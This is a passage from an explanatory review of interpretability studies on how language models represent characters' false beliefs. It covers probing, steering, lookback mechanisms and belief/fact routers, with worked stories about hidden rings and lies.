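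The directions carried over to other kinds of question. When Zhu and colleagues applied directions found with the belief questions to questions about what the protagonist would do next, Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 0.30 to 0.40. They also tested the directions on ToMi, an older collection with a very different style. In one ToMi story, Evelyn leaves a cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The story doesn't mention whether Evelyn saw this, so the model has to infer from her absence that she didn't. Pushing along the directions raised accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent, while a push in a random direction gave 63.3. The gain is modest, but it makes it less likely that the directions respond only to phrases such as "does not see".

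### Larger models, further training and reworded prompts

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They also used BigToM, but trained their probes on the residual stream at the last word instead of on individual attention heads.

Larger models gave better results for the protagonist's belief. Probes reached about 80 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60 per cent on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to training data, since Llama-2 learned from nearly seven times as much text. Only the Llama-2 score is above 75 per cent, the threshold for suggesting a combined signal.

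Further training on instructions or human feedback improved probe performance in smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 26 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but only marginally in the largest Llama-2. It is hard to tell whether this training made the models better at working out beliefs or led them to carry information they already had to the end of the text, where the probes looked for it.

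The oracle label was easy to read in every model. Probes reached 95 per cent accuracy even on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and in most models the signal appeared in the first layers. A model that small is unlikely to have a rich understanding of the situations in these stories, so the probes may be relying on a simple cue. In both versions of Noor's story, the true statement names the milk that was swapped in. A probe could learn to match the statement to the latest change without detecting truth in any general sense. The wide gap between the oracle and protagonist scores may therefore reflect how easy the oracle label is in these stories more than how models treat facts and beliefs.

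Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether their probes succeeded only because they had so many weights. They trained new probes on just the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions in which the activations varied most. These smaller probes generally kept most of the accuracy, which suggests that the information occupies a fairly small subspace, though that subspace may also hold other information.

The protagonist's belief was much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the facts were. Bortoletto and colleagues made four changes to the text:

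- They put ten random tokens before the belief statement.
- They added a second belief statement from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated the protagonist's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

Only the last change helped the protagonist probes. The other three generally lowered their accuracy, including the note about timing, which Bortoletto and colleagues had expected to make the task clearer. Oracle probes stayed accurate, falling only to about 95 per cent with the unrelated statement. If ten meaningless tokens can weaken the signal for Noor's belief, a detector for a victim's false belief would need testing on far messier text than these short stories.

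Models also held information that they failed to use. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 without further training answered only 44 per cent of false-belief questions correctly, even though a probe on its activations could recover the protagonist's belief about 80 per cent of the time. Bortoletto and colleagues tried to close this gap with contrastive activation addition, a method that needs no probe. For each layer $\ell$, they ran the model on a prompt $p$ with a positive completion $c^+$ and again with a negative one $c^-$, and averaged the difference between the activations over a set $D$ of such examples:

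$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left[a_\ell(p, c^+) - a_\ell(p, c^-)\right].$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model answered new questions. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 56 to 94 per cent and accuracy on true beliefs from 84 to 97 per cent. The share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47 to 91 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' method raised that share only to 59 per cent.

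The vector improved answers about both true and false beliefs, which makes it a better repair than a push towards the outdated answer. The model must therefore have been combining it with information from the story about what the protagonist knew. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but the evidence for that is less clear. The vector also improved answers to control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. In those stories her belief matches the facts, so a model can answer correctly without taking her perspective. The vector might instead make the model better at this type of question in general. As in the earlier study, questions about the facts of the false-belief stories would help distinguish these possibilities.

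### Two agents in a grid

Models that process video offer another test, because a video can show who is in a position to observe an event. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built GridToM, a dataset of 1,296 pairs of short videos and texts. Two agents move around a small grid with three rooms, and an agent behind a closed door can't see what happens outside. Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL.

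They found that many heads, from the middle layers to the last, carried the protagonist's perspective, whereas only a small group had done so in Mistral. The two results are hard to compare because the simple grid may make the task easier, as Li and colleagues suggest, and because the labels differ. An example counted as correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right inference about belief. A probe could therefore get part of its score by recognising whose view of the scene the input showed, without detecting what that agent believed.

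Pushing the activations along the probes' directions improved the answers. The share of scenarios in which LLaVA-Next-Video got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from flipping a coin for every answer. Qwen2-VL's share rose from 23.6 to 31.2 per cent. Here too the activations affect the answers, but neither model became good at the task.

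Without any intervention, GPT-4o given both the video and the text was right about every false belief but only 6.2 per cent of the true ones, and Llama-3.3-70B given the text alone got every false belief right and every true belief wrong. GPT-4o answered as if the agent had missed the event even when the door was open. High accuracy on false beliefs is therefore poor evidence that a model tracks them, because a model that always names the old location will get all of them right. Mistral had the opposite bias in Zhu and colleagues' tests, favouring the new state of affairs. The score that matters for either bias is how often a model gets both versions of a story right.

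### Shortcuts and the statistics of language

In 2023, Ullman's test with a transparent bag of popcorn raised the suspicion that models pass these tests by shortcuts. The same suspicion applies to internal evidence. If a model's answers follow the usual pattern of false-belief stories, its activations may follow it too, and a probe trained on such stories may detect only that pattern.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested how far this kind of learning from text can go. They gave 41 openly available models a set of 192 passages built from 12 scenarios. One character puts an object in a start location, and another moves it to an end location while the first is either present or away. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the researchers balanced which came first and which came last, so a model can't succeed by always repeating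 the latest place. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations as the next word:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{start}) - \log P(\text{end}).$$

If the model tracks what the first character knows, the log odds should be higher when that character was away.

The difference was statistically reliable in 14 of the 41 models, and in the right direction in all 14. The best models chose the correct location in 74.5 per cent of passages, compared with 82.7 per cent for human readers, and the average model did so in 56.4 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

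Trott and colleagues also asked whether these probabilities could account for the answers of 613 human participants. If people relied only on the kind of statistical information that a model learns from text, then whether the character saw the move should not help to predict their answers once the model's log odds are taken into account. For all 41 models, it still helped. The best-matching model accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers between passages. Learning to predict text can therefore produce some sensitivity to what characters know, but these models showed less of it than people do. The models tested did not include leading commercial systems, which Trott and colleagues think could plausibly do better.

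The verb in the test sentence affected the answers, which has direct consequences for research on models' internals. Some passages ended with "John thinks the book is in the", and others with "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks", whether or not John had seen the move. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may imply that the belief is false, since speakers often use it for claims that are uncertain or wrong. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across models, so text statistics could explain this bias, even though they could not explain the effect of what John saw.

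The ring stories in the opening section ended with "Tom thinks the ring is in the". If an intervention changes the model's answer, it may have changed the model's response to the verb "thinks" as well as its representation of Tom's belief. A careful experiment would also use the ending "Tom looks for the ring in the" and include versions in which Tom knows the truth.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same passages to find out when the ability appears, testing copies of models saved at successive points in training. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. In the Olmo2 family, trained on about ten times as much text, the smallest model also failed, and only the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models improved, late in their initial training. The ability apparently requires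 both a large model and a great deal of training text. The Pythia result fits with the weak protagonist probes that Bortoletto and colleagues found in that family.

The models' ability to track false beliefs was fragile. After initial training, the two successful models beat chance on false beliefs when the text used "thinks", but scored below chance when it used "looks for". Around the time the 13-billion-parameter model improved on false beliefs, its accuracy dropped suddenly on "thinks" passages where the character knows the truth. Part of its improvement therefore seems to come from increasingly treating "thinks" as a sign of error. Later training on instructions and preferences did improve its answers to the "looks for" version, which is harder because it doesn't mention belief.

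Rivière and colleagues then checked whether the model had followed the rest of the story. It learned to report where the object was at the start and the end before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, as one would expect if answering them depends on understanding the scene. It could also name the character who moved the object, but it was poor at naming the character who had first put it in place, even though it tracked that character's belief best.

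The model was also wrong about the character who moved the object. This character always knows where the object is, yet when the text ended with "Marta thinks", the model favoured the old location. The error was worse when the other character had a false belief, so that belief seems to have affected the model's answer about the character who knew the truth. A model that kept separate representations of the two characters' beliefs, and used them properly, should not make this kind of error.

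### From a missed event to a lie

These studies mostly concern people whose beliefs are out of date. In BigToM, the events that make the protagonist's belief false include a coworker's honest mistake, a monkey eating ripe mangoes, a wave damaging coral and a power cut, none of which is an attempt to deceive. The template records what happened and whether the protagonist noticed, but not whether anyone intended her to form a false belief. If a character did mean to mislead her, neither the oracle label nor the protagonist label would show it.

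The findings apply most easily to the hiding version of the ring story, which differs from the unseen move only in Mara's purpose. If a model can track Noor's belief about the milk, there is no obvious reason it would fail to track Tom's belief about the drawer.

A spoken lie is a harder case than an unseen change. Noor's false belief was once true, because the pitcher did contain oat milk. A model could get her belief right by applying a record of the earlier situation to anyone who missed the change. That method gives the wrong answer after Mara's lie, because the ring has been in the drawer and in the tin, but never in the vase, where Tom now believes it is.

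A researcher could test whether a probe trained on missed events has learned more than this method by giving it the story of the lie with each of three statements about where the ring is. The table shows which statements the probe should mark as believed by Tom, depending on what it detects.

| What the probe detects | Drawer | Tin | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present facts | no | yes | no |
| The situation before a change Tom missed | yes | no | no |
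| What Mara told Tom | no | no | yes |
| Tom's belief | no | no | yes |

If the probe's answer were "drawer", it would have learned to find outdated facts, however well it did on Noor. "Vase" would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether the probe had detected Tom's belief or Mara's words. The researcher would again need the case in which the lie is doubted to tell these apart.

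## How a model retrieves what each character believes

Zhu and colleagues' probes showed that a model's activations held information about Noor's belief, but did not show how the model had worked it out from the story. Prakash and colleagues give a step-by-step account, first posted in May 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In their account, the model stores each fact with a label for the character it concerns, and uses that label to find the fact when a question mentions the character.

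### Bob, Carla and two drinks

In the standard story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The text ends with a question such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", and the right answer is coffee. If the question is about what Carla believes the bottle contains, the right answer is "unknown", because she did not see what Bob did. The prompt begins with instructions that a character forms a belief only by doing something or by being able to observe it, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

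Prakash and colleagues built this collection of stories, called CausalToM, because it is hard to change one detail of an existing story without contradicting the rest. In one BigToM story, for example, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood, so the flood would make no sense if the gate stayed closed. In CausalToM, they could replace any character, container or drink independently.

Prakash and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 92 per cent when it did. In each experiment, they used 80 pairs of stories and repeated the same swap of activations at every layer. They kept only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so their account covers only how it gets these questions right.

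### Pointers, addresses and payloads

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2 because the story introduces Bob first. Each ID is a pattern in a small subspace of the model's activations.

The model then combines the related IDs at the word for the drink, which comes last in each sentence.

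| Word | Character ID | Container ID | Drink ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs, character 2 and container 2, to the last word of the prompt. It then finds an earlier word that holds the same pair, "coffee", and fetches only the drink's ID, drink 2, from it. Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback. In the next step, the answer lookback, the model uses the drink's ID to return to the same word and fetch "coffee" itself.

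Both steps have the same three parts. The address is a reference stored at an earlier word, the payload is the information stored beside it, and the pointer is a second copy of the reference at the later word where the model needs the information. In a library, the shelf mark on a book would be the address, the same mark copied onto a slip of paper would be the pointer, and the book's text would be the payload.

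An attention head can do the matching. The opening section described a weight $A_{ij}$ that sets how much word $i$ takes from word $j$. The model computes it from the residual streams $x_i$ and $x_j$ at the two words:

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed matrices and $d$ is the number of dimensions the head uses for matching. If $x_i$ contains a pointer and $x_j$ contains the matching address, the product is large, most of the weight falls on word $j$, and the head copies the payload from there.

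Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model processes the story before it receives the question. It stores addresses beside information that may be useful later, so it doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

### The answer that belongs to neither story

In the most striking experiment, mentioned earlier, the model answered "beer". The original story is the one above, with the question about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is coffee. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, so the right answer is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last word of the second story into the original, so the result depends on what that vector holds.

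| What the copied vector holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The drink itself | tea |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| A reference to the first drink in the story | beer |

When the vector was copied at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When it was copied after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The last word therefore seems to hold a reference to the drink in the middle layers and the drink itself near the end, which suggests that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

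The answer "beer" is strong evidence for a reference because it is hard to explain otherwise. The second story contains no beer, so the copied vector could not have brought the word from there. The original story contains beer, but the model had no reason to choose it because the question was about Carla's cup. However, the original story has only two drinks, so any disturbance that steered the model away from coffee might have produced "beer".

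Prakash and colleagues tested the binding lookback in a similar way. They took two stories with the same characters, containers and drinks but with the sentences in the opposite order, and swapped the vectors at matching drink words. "Beer" received the vector of the "beer" that came second in the other story. If the vectors carried only word meanings, the answer would stay "coffee". If they carried ordering IDs, "beer" would now be linked to character 2 and container 2, and the model should answer "beer". The answer did change to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. In the May 2025 version of the study, they ran this swap on a subspace of 14 dimensions.

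To find where the IDs come from, they replaced the vectors at the names and containers but kept those at the drinks fixed. This should change the pointer but not the address, so the model should fetch the wrong drink. It did when they made the swap between layers 20 and 34. When they let the vectors at the drinks update as well, the answer mostly stayed the same, as the account predicts, because the pointer and the address had changed together and still matched.

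| Layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | What the model holds, and where |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Ordering IDs at the words for the characters and containers |
| 33–38 | The matching character, container and drink IDs at the word for the drink |
| 34–52 | The ID of the correct drink at the last word |
| 52–56 | The last word's reference to the drink gives way to the drink itself |

### When one character can see another

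Some CausalToM stories add two sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." These change the correct answer about what Bob believes is in the cup from "unknown" to coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third step, the visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the visibility sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and carries another to later words as a pointer. When the model processes the question, it matches the pointer to the address and retrieves information about Carla, so it can include her actions in what Bob knows.

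To test this, the researchers used stories in which the character the question asks about cannot see the other character, so the correct answer is "unknown". They then copied in activations from stories in which that character can see the other, and recorded when the model's answer changed to the drink.

| Where they replaced the vectors | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
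| The question and answer words | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between separate copies of the visibility ID, which the model has made by layer 24. Changing only the sentence leaves the old pointer in place, and changing only the question leaves the old address. Changing both makes the pointer and address match again.

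This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. If the model simply moved information from the sentence to the question over several layers, each swap might replace only part of it, which could also leave a gap. The combined swap replaces the information everywhere it is likely to be, so it should work under almost any explanation.

The payload's contents are also unsettled. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it contains the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model would then use to find the right drink. To check this, they blocked information from earlier sentences from reaching the second visibility sentence. The swap then produced the expected answer less often, even when they restored the connection from layer 15 onwards, by which point the model should already have formed the character IDs. This suggests that the sentence needs something else from the earlier text, but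 the test doesn't identify what.

Stories with only two characters cannot show whether the payload means "Carla" or "Bob knows everything". If Bob can see Carla, he can see everything he did not do himself, so both meanings would give the same answers. Adding a third character, Dan, whom Bob cannot see, would distinguish these meanings. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, but none of their three models could consistently solve the ones with visibility sentences.

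### Other stories, other models and longer lists

Prakash and colleagues used Noor's story to test their account on false beliefs. In the version where the right answer is almond milk, they replaced the vector at the last word with one from an unrelated BigToM story, where the right answer was "thrilling plot". That was the first of the two possible answers to appear in its story, as oat milk was in Noor's. The model answered "oat milk" when they copied the vector between layers 33 and 51, and "thrilling plot" when they copied it after layer 59. These ranges are close to those in CausalToM.

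The researchers also swapped activations between stories in which the protagonist notices the change and stories in which she doesn't, and the model's answer switched between her true and her outdated belief. The pattern across layers again resembled the one in CausalToM. They call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on these less regular stories.

The reference to the correct answer had the same role in both collections but occupied significantly different subspaces. A detector that checked only one fixed set of directions could therefore work on stories about drinks and fail on others, even if the model used the same method for all of them.

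Prakash and colleagues also repeated the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same pattern, although they swapped only whole vectors because searching for subspaces would have taken too much computation. Qwen also used the binding and answer lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. With three drinks, steering a model away from one no longer leaves only one alternative, which helps with the weakness in the "beer" experiment.

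Ordering IDs become less reliable as a story gets longer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of matched items, such as people and the things they love. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. They replaced the last word's vector with the one from another list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. If the vector refers to the answer by its position, the model should now produce "jam", the second item in the original list. If the vector refers to the name "Ann", the model should produce "ale", and if it refers directly to the answer "pie", the model should produce "pie".

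All three kinds of reference affected the answers. In a list of 20 groups of three matched items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of one small model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two kinds. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three into an account whose predictions agreed with the models' probabilities for the next word about 95 per cent of the time.

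In a long story with many characters, a model might find Tom's belief partly through his name instead of his place in the order. It could still distinguish his belief from Mara's, but an experiment that tested only for ordering IDs would miss part of how it did so.

### Applying the account to the unseen move

In the unseen-move story, Tom keeps a ring in a drawer, and Mara moves it to a tin while he is out. If the model handles places the same way it handles drinks, it should store two sets of IDs.

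| Word | Character ID | Object ID | Place ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 1 (Tom) | 1 (ring) | 1 |
| tin | 2 (Mara) | 1 (ring) | 2 |

A question about Tom and the ring would lead to "drawer", and one about Mara and the ring would lead to "tin". The activations could hold both beliefs at once because each would have its own address. The model could then answer either question without determining which belief is true.

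However, this requires the character ID to do more than it does in CausalToM. Each container there has only one drink, so "cup" is enough to pick out "coffee", and the character determines only whether the answer is the drink or "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues exchanged only the character IDs, the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. But no CausalToM story requires the model to choose between two values for the same object based on whose belief the question is about. Noor's story has two kinds of milk in one pitcher, but the questions in the BigToM experiments are only about the protagonist's belief.

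CausalToM also differs in that it covers ignorance rather than false belief. Carla has no belief about the bottle, whereas Tom is wrong about where the ring is. To answer correctly about Tom's belief, the model must still be able to retrieve the ring's old location after the ring has moved.

There is some evidence that models keep old information in this way. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts without characters. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items in R and S, the model is asked what Box R contains. It might update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it might keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when asked, by treating the question about R as a question about the original contents of S.

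The results favoured the second method. Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction. In one model, Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads.

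Oh and Demberg also tested whether certain heads act as a pointer. From a prompt whose answer was in the other position, they copied only the heads' attention weights, which determine where information comes from. The raw score for "rabbit", the item in that position, rose by 6.79. When they used a control prompt with different items but the same answer position, the score for that prompt's item rose by only 0.26. This supports the idea of a lookback without relying on stories about beliefs.

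If a model treated the ring in the same way, it would still have a record of the ring being in the drawer after Mara moved it. The model could then answer a question about the facts by applying the move, and a question about Tom's belief by leaving it out. Whether models do this is an open question, because nobody in Oh and Demberg's prompts is unaware of the swap. The IDs would be the same whether Mara moved the ring to hide it or just moved it unseen, because they don't record why she moved it.

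### Applying the account to the lie

No CausalToM story contains a false statement or a character who wants to mislead anyone. The instructions also rule out belief by hearsay, since characters can form beliefs only from their own actions and what they can observe. Taken literally, this rule would leave Tom with no belief that the ring is in the vase, so a test on lies would need different instructions.

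The lie also makes it unclear whose ID belongs with "vase". In CausalToM, the person who acts is also the person who knows, and the model can bind the drink to that person. When Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the vase, she acts, but Tom forms the belief. If the model bound the place to the speaker, it would store "vase" under Mara, who believes the ring is in the tin.

The visibility lookback suggests another way the model could retrieve Tom's belief. "Tom believes her" could work like "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and let the model retrieve information stored under Mara for Tom. But if the payload is only Mara's ordering ID, as Prakash and colleagues suspect it would be for an observed character, the model still has to select what Mara said rather than what she believes, and the two differ when she lies.

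| Version | Answer about Tom if the model fetches Mara's belief | Answer if it fetches her words | What Tom believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | tin | tin | tin |
| Honest mistake | vase | vase | vase |
| Lie | tin | vase | vase |
| Mistaken liar | tin | vase | vase |

A model could therefore use a method that works for every honest conversation but fails on every lie. To handle lies too, it must store what Mara says separately from what she believes, and retrieve only what she says when working out what Tom believes.

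If the story states that Tom believes the ring is in the vase, the model may not need a lookback. In Steele and colleagues' account, the model uses a lookback for beliefs it must infer from what a character saw, while a belief stated in the text goes directly into the subspace that holds the value. An experiment on lies should therefore leave Tom's belief for the model to infer. A separate subspace, which Steele and colleagues call the router, selects whose version of the facts the model gives, but they have not shown that it is the same as the pointer in a lookback.

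The doubted lie could be used for such a test. Two stories could differ only in whether Tom trusts Mara, so that he thinks the ring is in the vase if he trusts her and in the drawer if he doubts her. Researchers could copy activations from the trusting version into the doubting one at the sentence about trust, at the question, and at both, as Prakash and colleagues did for visibility. If the same mechanism is at work, the answer about Tom's belief should change from "drawer" to "vase", and in some range of layers it should change only when activations are copied at both places. The answer about where Mara believes the ring is should remain "tin" throughout.

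## Whether beliefs and facts are stored apart

A lookback can explain how a model finds the value that goes with a character, such as the drawer for Tom, but not whether the model stores believed values separately from true ones. In a July 2026 preprint, Steele and colleagues conclude that the models they tested keep both kinds of value in one subspace, and that a second subspace, at the question, selects which value the model reads out.

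### One cup and two colours

In the main test, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. The sentences stating her belief and the real colour come in random order, and the text then ends in one of three ways. The right answer is blue after "Anna thinks the cup is" and red after "In fact the cup is". The third ending, "The cup is", shows which version a model uses by default, which was reality in at least 75 per cent of cases.

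Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions tended to repeat the latest colour. Steele and colleagues therefore put a few solved examples before each test, using different verbs and sentence patterns so a model couldn't succeed by copying their form. With these examples, the three main models were right about Anna's belief 90 to 98 per cent of the time and about the real cup 97 to 100 per cent.

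To find the directions that carry the colour, the researchers used a method called Distributed Alignment Search. It starts with pairs of runs that have different answers, say blue in one and red in the other. If $h$ is the vector at the chosen word in the first run and $h_{\text{donor}}$ the vector in the second, the search looks for

$$\max_R \; \sum \log p\left(\text{donor's colour} \mid h + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)\right).$$

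The rows of $R$ are a few directions at right angles to each other, and the sum runs over many pairs. The expression after the bar is the swap described in the opening section, with $R^{\top}R$ in place of $P$.

### A slot that serves both

If believed colours and true colours had separate subspaces, directions found by changing the answer about Anna should have little effect on the answer about the real cup. Steele and colleagues divided this effect by the directions' effect on the answer they were optimised for, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace from both. Separate subspaces would give a value near 0. The values were 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, and they were similar when the directions were found using the answer about the real cup and tested on the answer about Anna. Using materials instead of colours gave 0.94. Steele and colleagues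 call this subspace a value slot because it holds a value whoever it belongs to.

A simpler explanation is that the subspace holds only the colour the model is about to produce, which would serve questions about Anna's belief and about reality equally well. The preprint places the slot at the word that carries the value, but it describes the swap as happening when the model answers. By then the model may already have chosen between Anna's belief and reality. The depth of the layers is some evidence against this explanation. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result held at five layers from a quarter to three quarters of the way through, whereas in the much larger Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied, the drink reached the last word only about 70 per cent of the way through.

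### The switch at the question

The models answer questions about belief and fact differently, so if the slot doesn't separate the two, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last word of the question. They took a second text, called an anchor, which states a belief about an object of a different kind and colour, such as someone's belief that a bowl is green. They then copied a small part of the anchor's vector into the bare question about the cup. The model's answer depends on what information that part contains.

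| What the copied part carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| The anchor's colour | green |
| An instruction to read out the believed version | blue |

In all 90 test items, the model answered with the believed colour of that item's cup, never the anchor's colour. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect, making the model answer a question about Anna's belief with the cup's true colour, again in every case. Steele and colleagues call the subspace that causes this switch the router.

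The search optimised each router to make its own switch, so testing a router on a different switch is more informative. The router for belief mostly couldn't produce the switch to reality, though it should have been able to if belief and reality were opposite values of a single variable.

| Model | Router: highest leakage into the other switch | Value slot: transfer from belief to fact or back |
|---|---|---|
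| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.16 | 0.95 |

The preprint gives different figures for the highest leakage. Its main results give 0.16, while the text mentions maxima of 0.20 and 0.28, partly for additional Qwen models. All are below 0.30, the limit the researchers set before they tested Mistral and OLMo. The two routers also point in nearly perpendicular directions.

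Swaps alone can't answer Sutter and colleagues' warning about flexible searches, so Steele and colleagues also deleted the router's part of the vector, without using a donor. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 to 0 per cent, and deleting the reality router cut correct answers about the real colour from 100 to 2 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same deletions cut correct answers from 60 to 0 per cent and from 77 to 2 per cent. Deleting the other router or a random subspace of the same size made little difference. This is the best evidence in the study that the models rely on these directions, although the Qwen model was not very accurate to begin with.

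One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief anchor into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the anchor texts producing slightly unusual activations. On Mistral the same control was uninformative, because a random subspace did about as well as the router.

The evidence is also limited to models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems, and to texts from a few short templates in which the answer is always a colour or a material. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models passed the researchers' accuracy thresholds on only one of five samples of test items, though the transfer was stable across all five. A router found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", but the researchers tested this on only one model.

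### Heads for belief and heads for fact

A different kind of experiment gives some independent support. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that designs and runs studies of language models. One of its studies was about false beliefs concerning general knowledge. For example, the model might be told that someone believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, then asked either what that person thinks the atomic number is or what it actually is.

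In Pythia-1B, a small model, the system found one attention head that mattered for answering about the person's belief and three that mattered for answering about the fact. Switching off the first head reduced accuracy about the belief from 86 to 34 per cent and left accuracy about the fact at 71 per cent. Switching off the other three reduced accuracy about the fact from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy about the belief to 100 per cent. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case.

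These results fit separate mechanisms for reading out belief and fact, and the rise to 100 per cent suggests that the two compete. But the belief comes from the prompt and the fact from training, so the heads might separate copying from recall, regardless of who believes what. That separation wouldn't help the model tell belief from fact in the ring story, where the text supplies both.

### What a probe still picks up

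The value slot seems to conflict with the probing studies, in which researchers could read both a character's belief and the facts from the activations. It also seems to conflict with one of Steele and colleagues' own results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained a probe to tell whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe was right every time from layer 1 to layer 28, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance.

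Both can be true because the vector at "blue" holds more than the slot. It contains the colour, in directions that control the answer, and also some trace of the surrounding sentence. A probe can use any of this, whereas the search picks out only what changes the colour. The trace may be simple. "Anna believes" comes before one colour and "In reality" before the other, so an attention head in the first layer could copy enough of those words for the probe to score perfectly.

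To say that a model has separate representations of what Tom believes and where the ring is could therefore mean several things:

- The two places stand at different words, so the model has a vector for each. That much is true of any text that mentions both.
- Something at each word distinguishes a believed place from a true one. The probe supports this for Anna's cup.
- Believed places and true places occupy different subspaces. The value-slot result counts against this.
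- Different components select the two places when a question comes. The router result supports this.

The last kind of separation has a drawback for detecting deception. Steele and colleagues found the router at the question, and they think the model rereads the value from the text when needed. If a model reads about Mara's lie and nobody asks about Tom, the router may play no role. A detector would then have to rely on the trace at the word "vase", and no one has shown that the model uses that trace.

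The experiment with Anna also has only one believer, so a router that selects "the believed version" would give the same answers as one that selects "Anna's version". Mara and Tom disagree about the ring, so a model answering a question about one of them has to select the right person as well as belief over fact. The evidence for the router doesn't show how a model selects the person.

### Beliefs the text states and beliefs the model works out

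Steele and colleagues compared stated beliefs, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", with derived beliefs, which the model has to infer from what a character could see. In a typical item, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The text ends with "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue.

In the models without instruction training, the subspace found for either stated or derived beliefs had 74 to 97 per cent of its usual effect when used to steer the other kind. The two subspaces had eight dimensions each and shared about three. Both kinds of belief therefore seem to end up in much the same value slot. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the subspace for stated beliefs had only 47 per cent of its usual effect on derived beliefs, while the subspace for derived beliefs had 89 per cent of its usual effect on stated ones.

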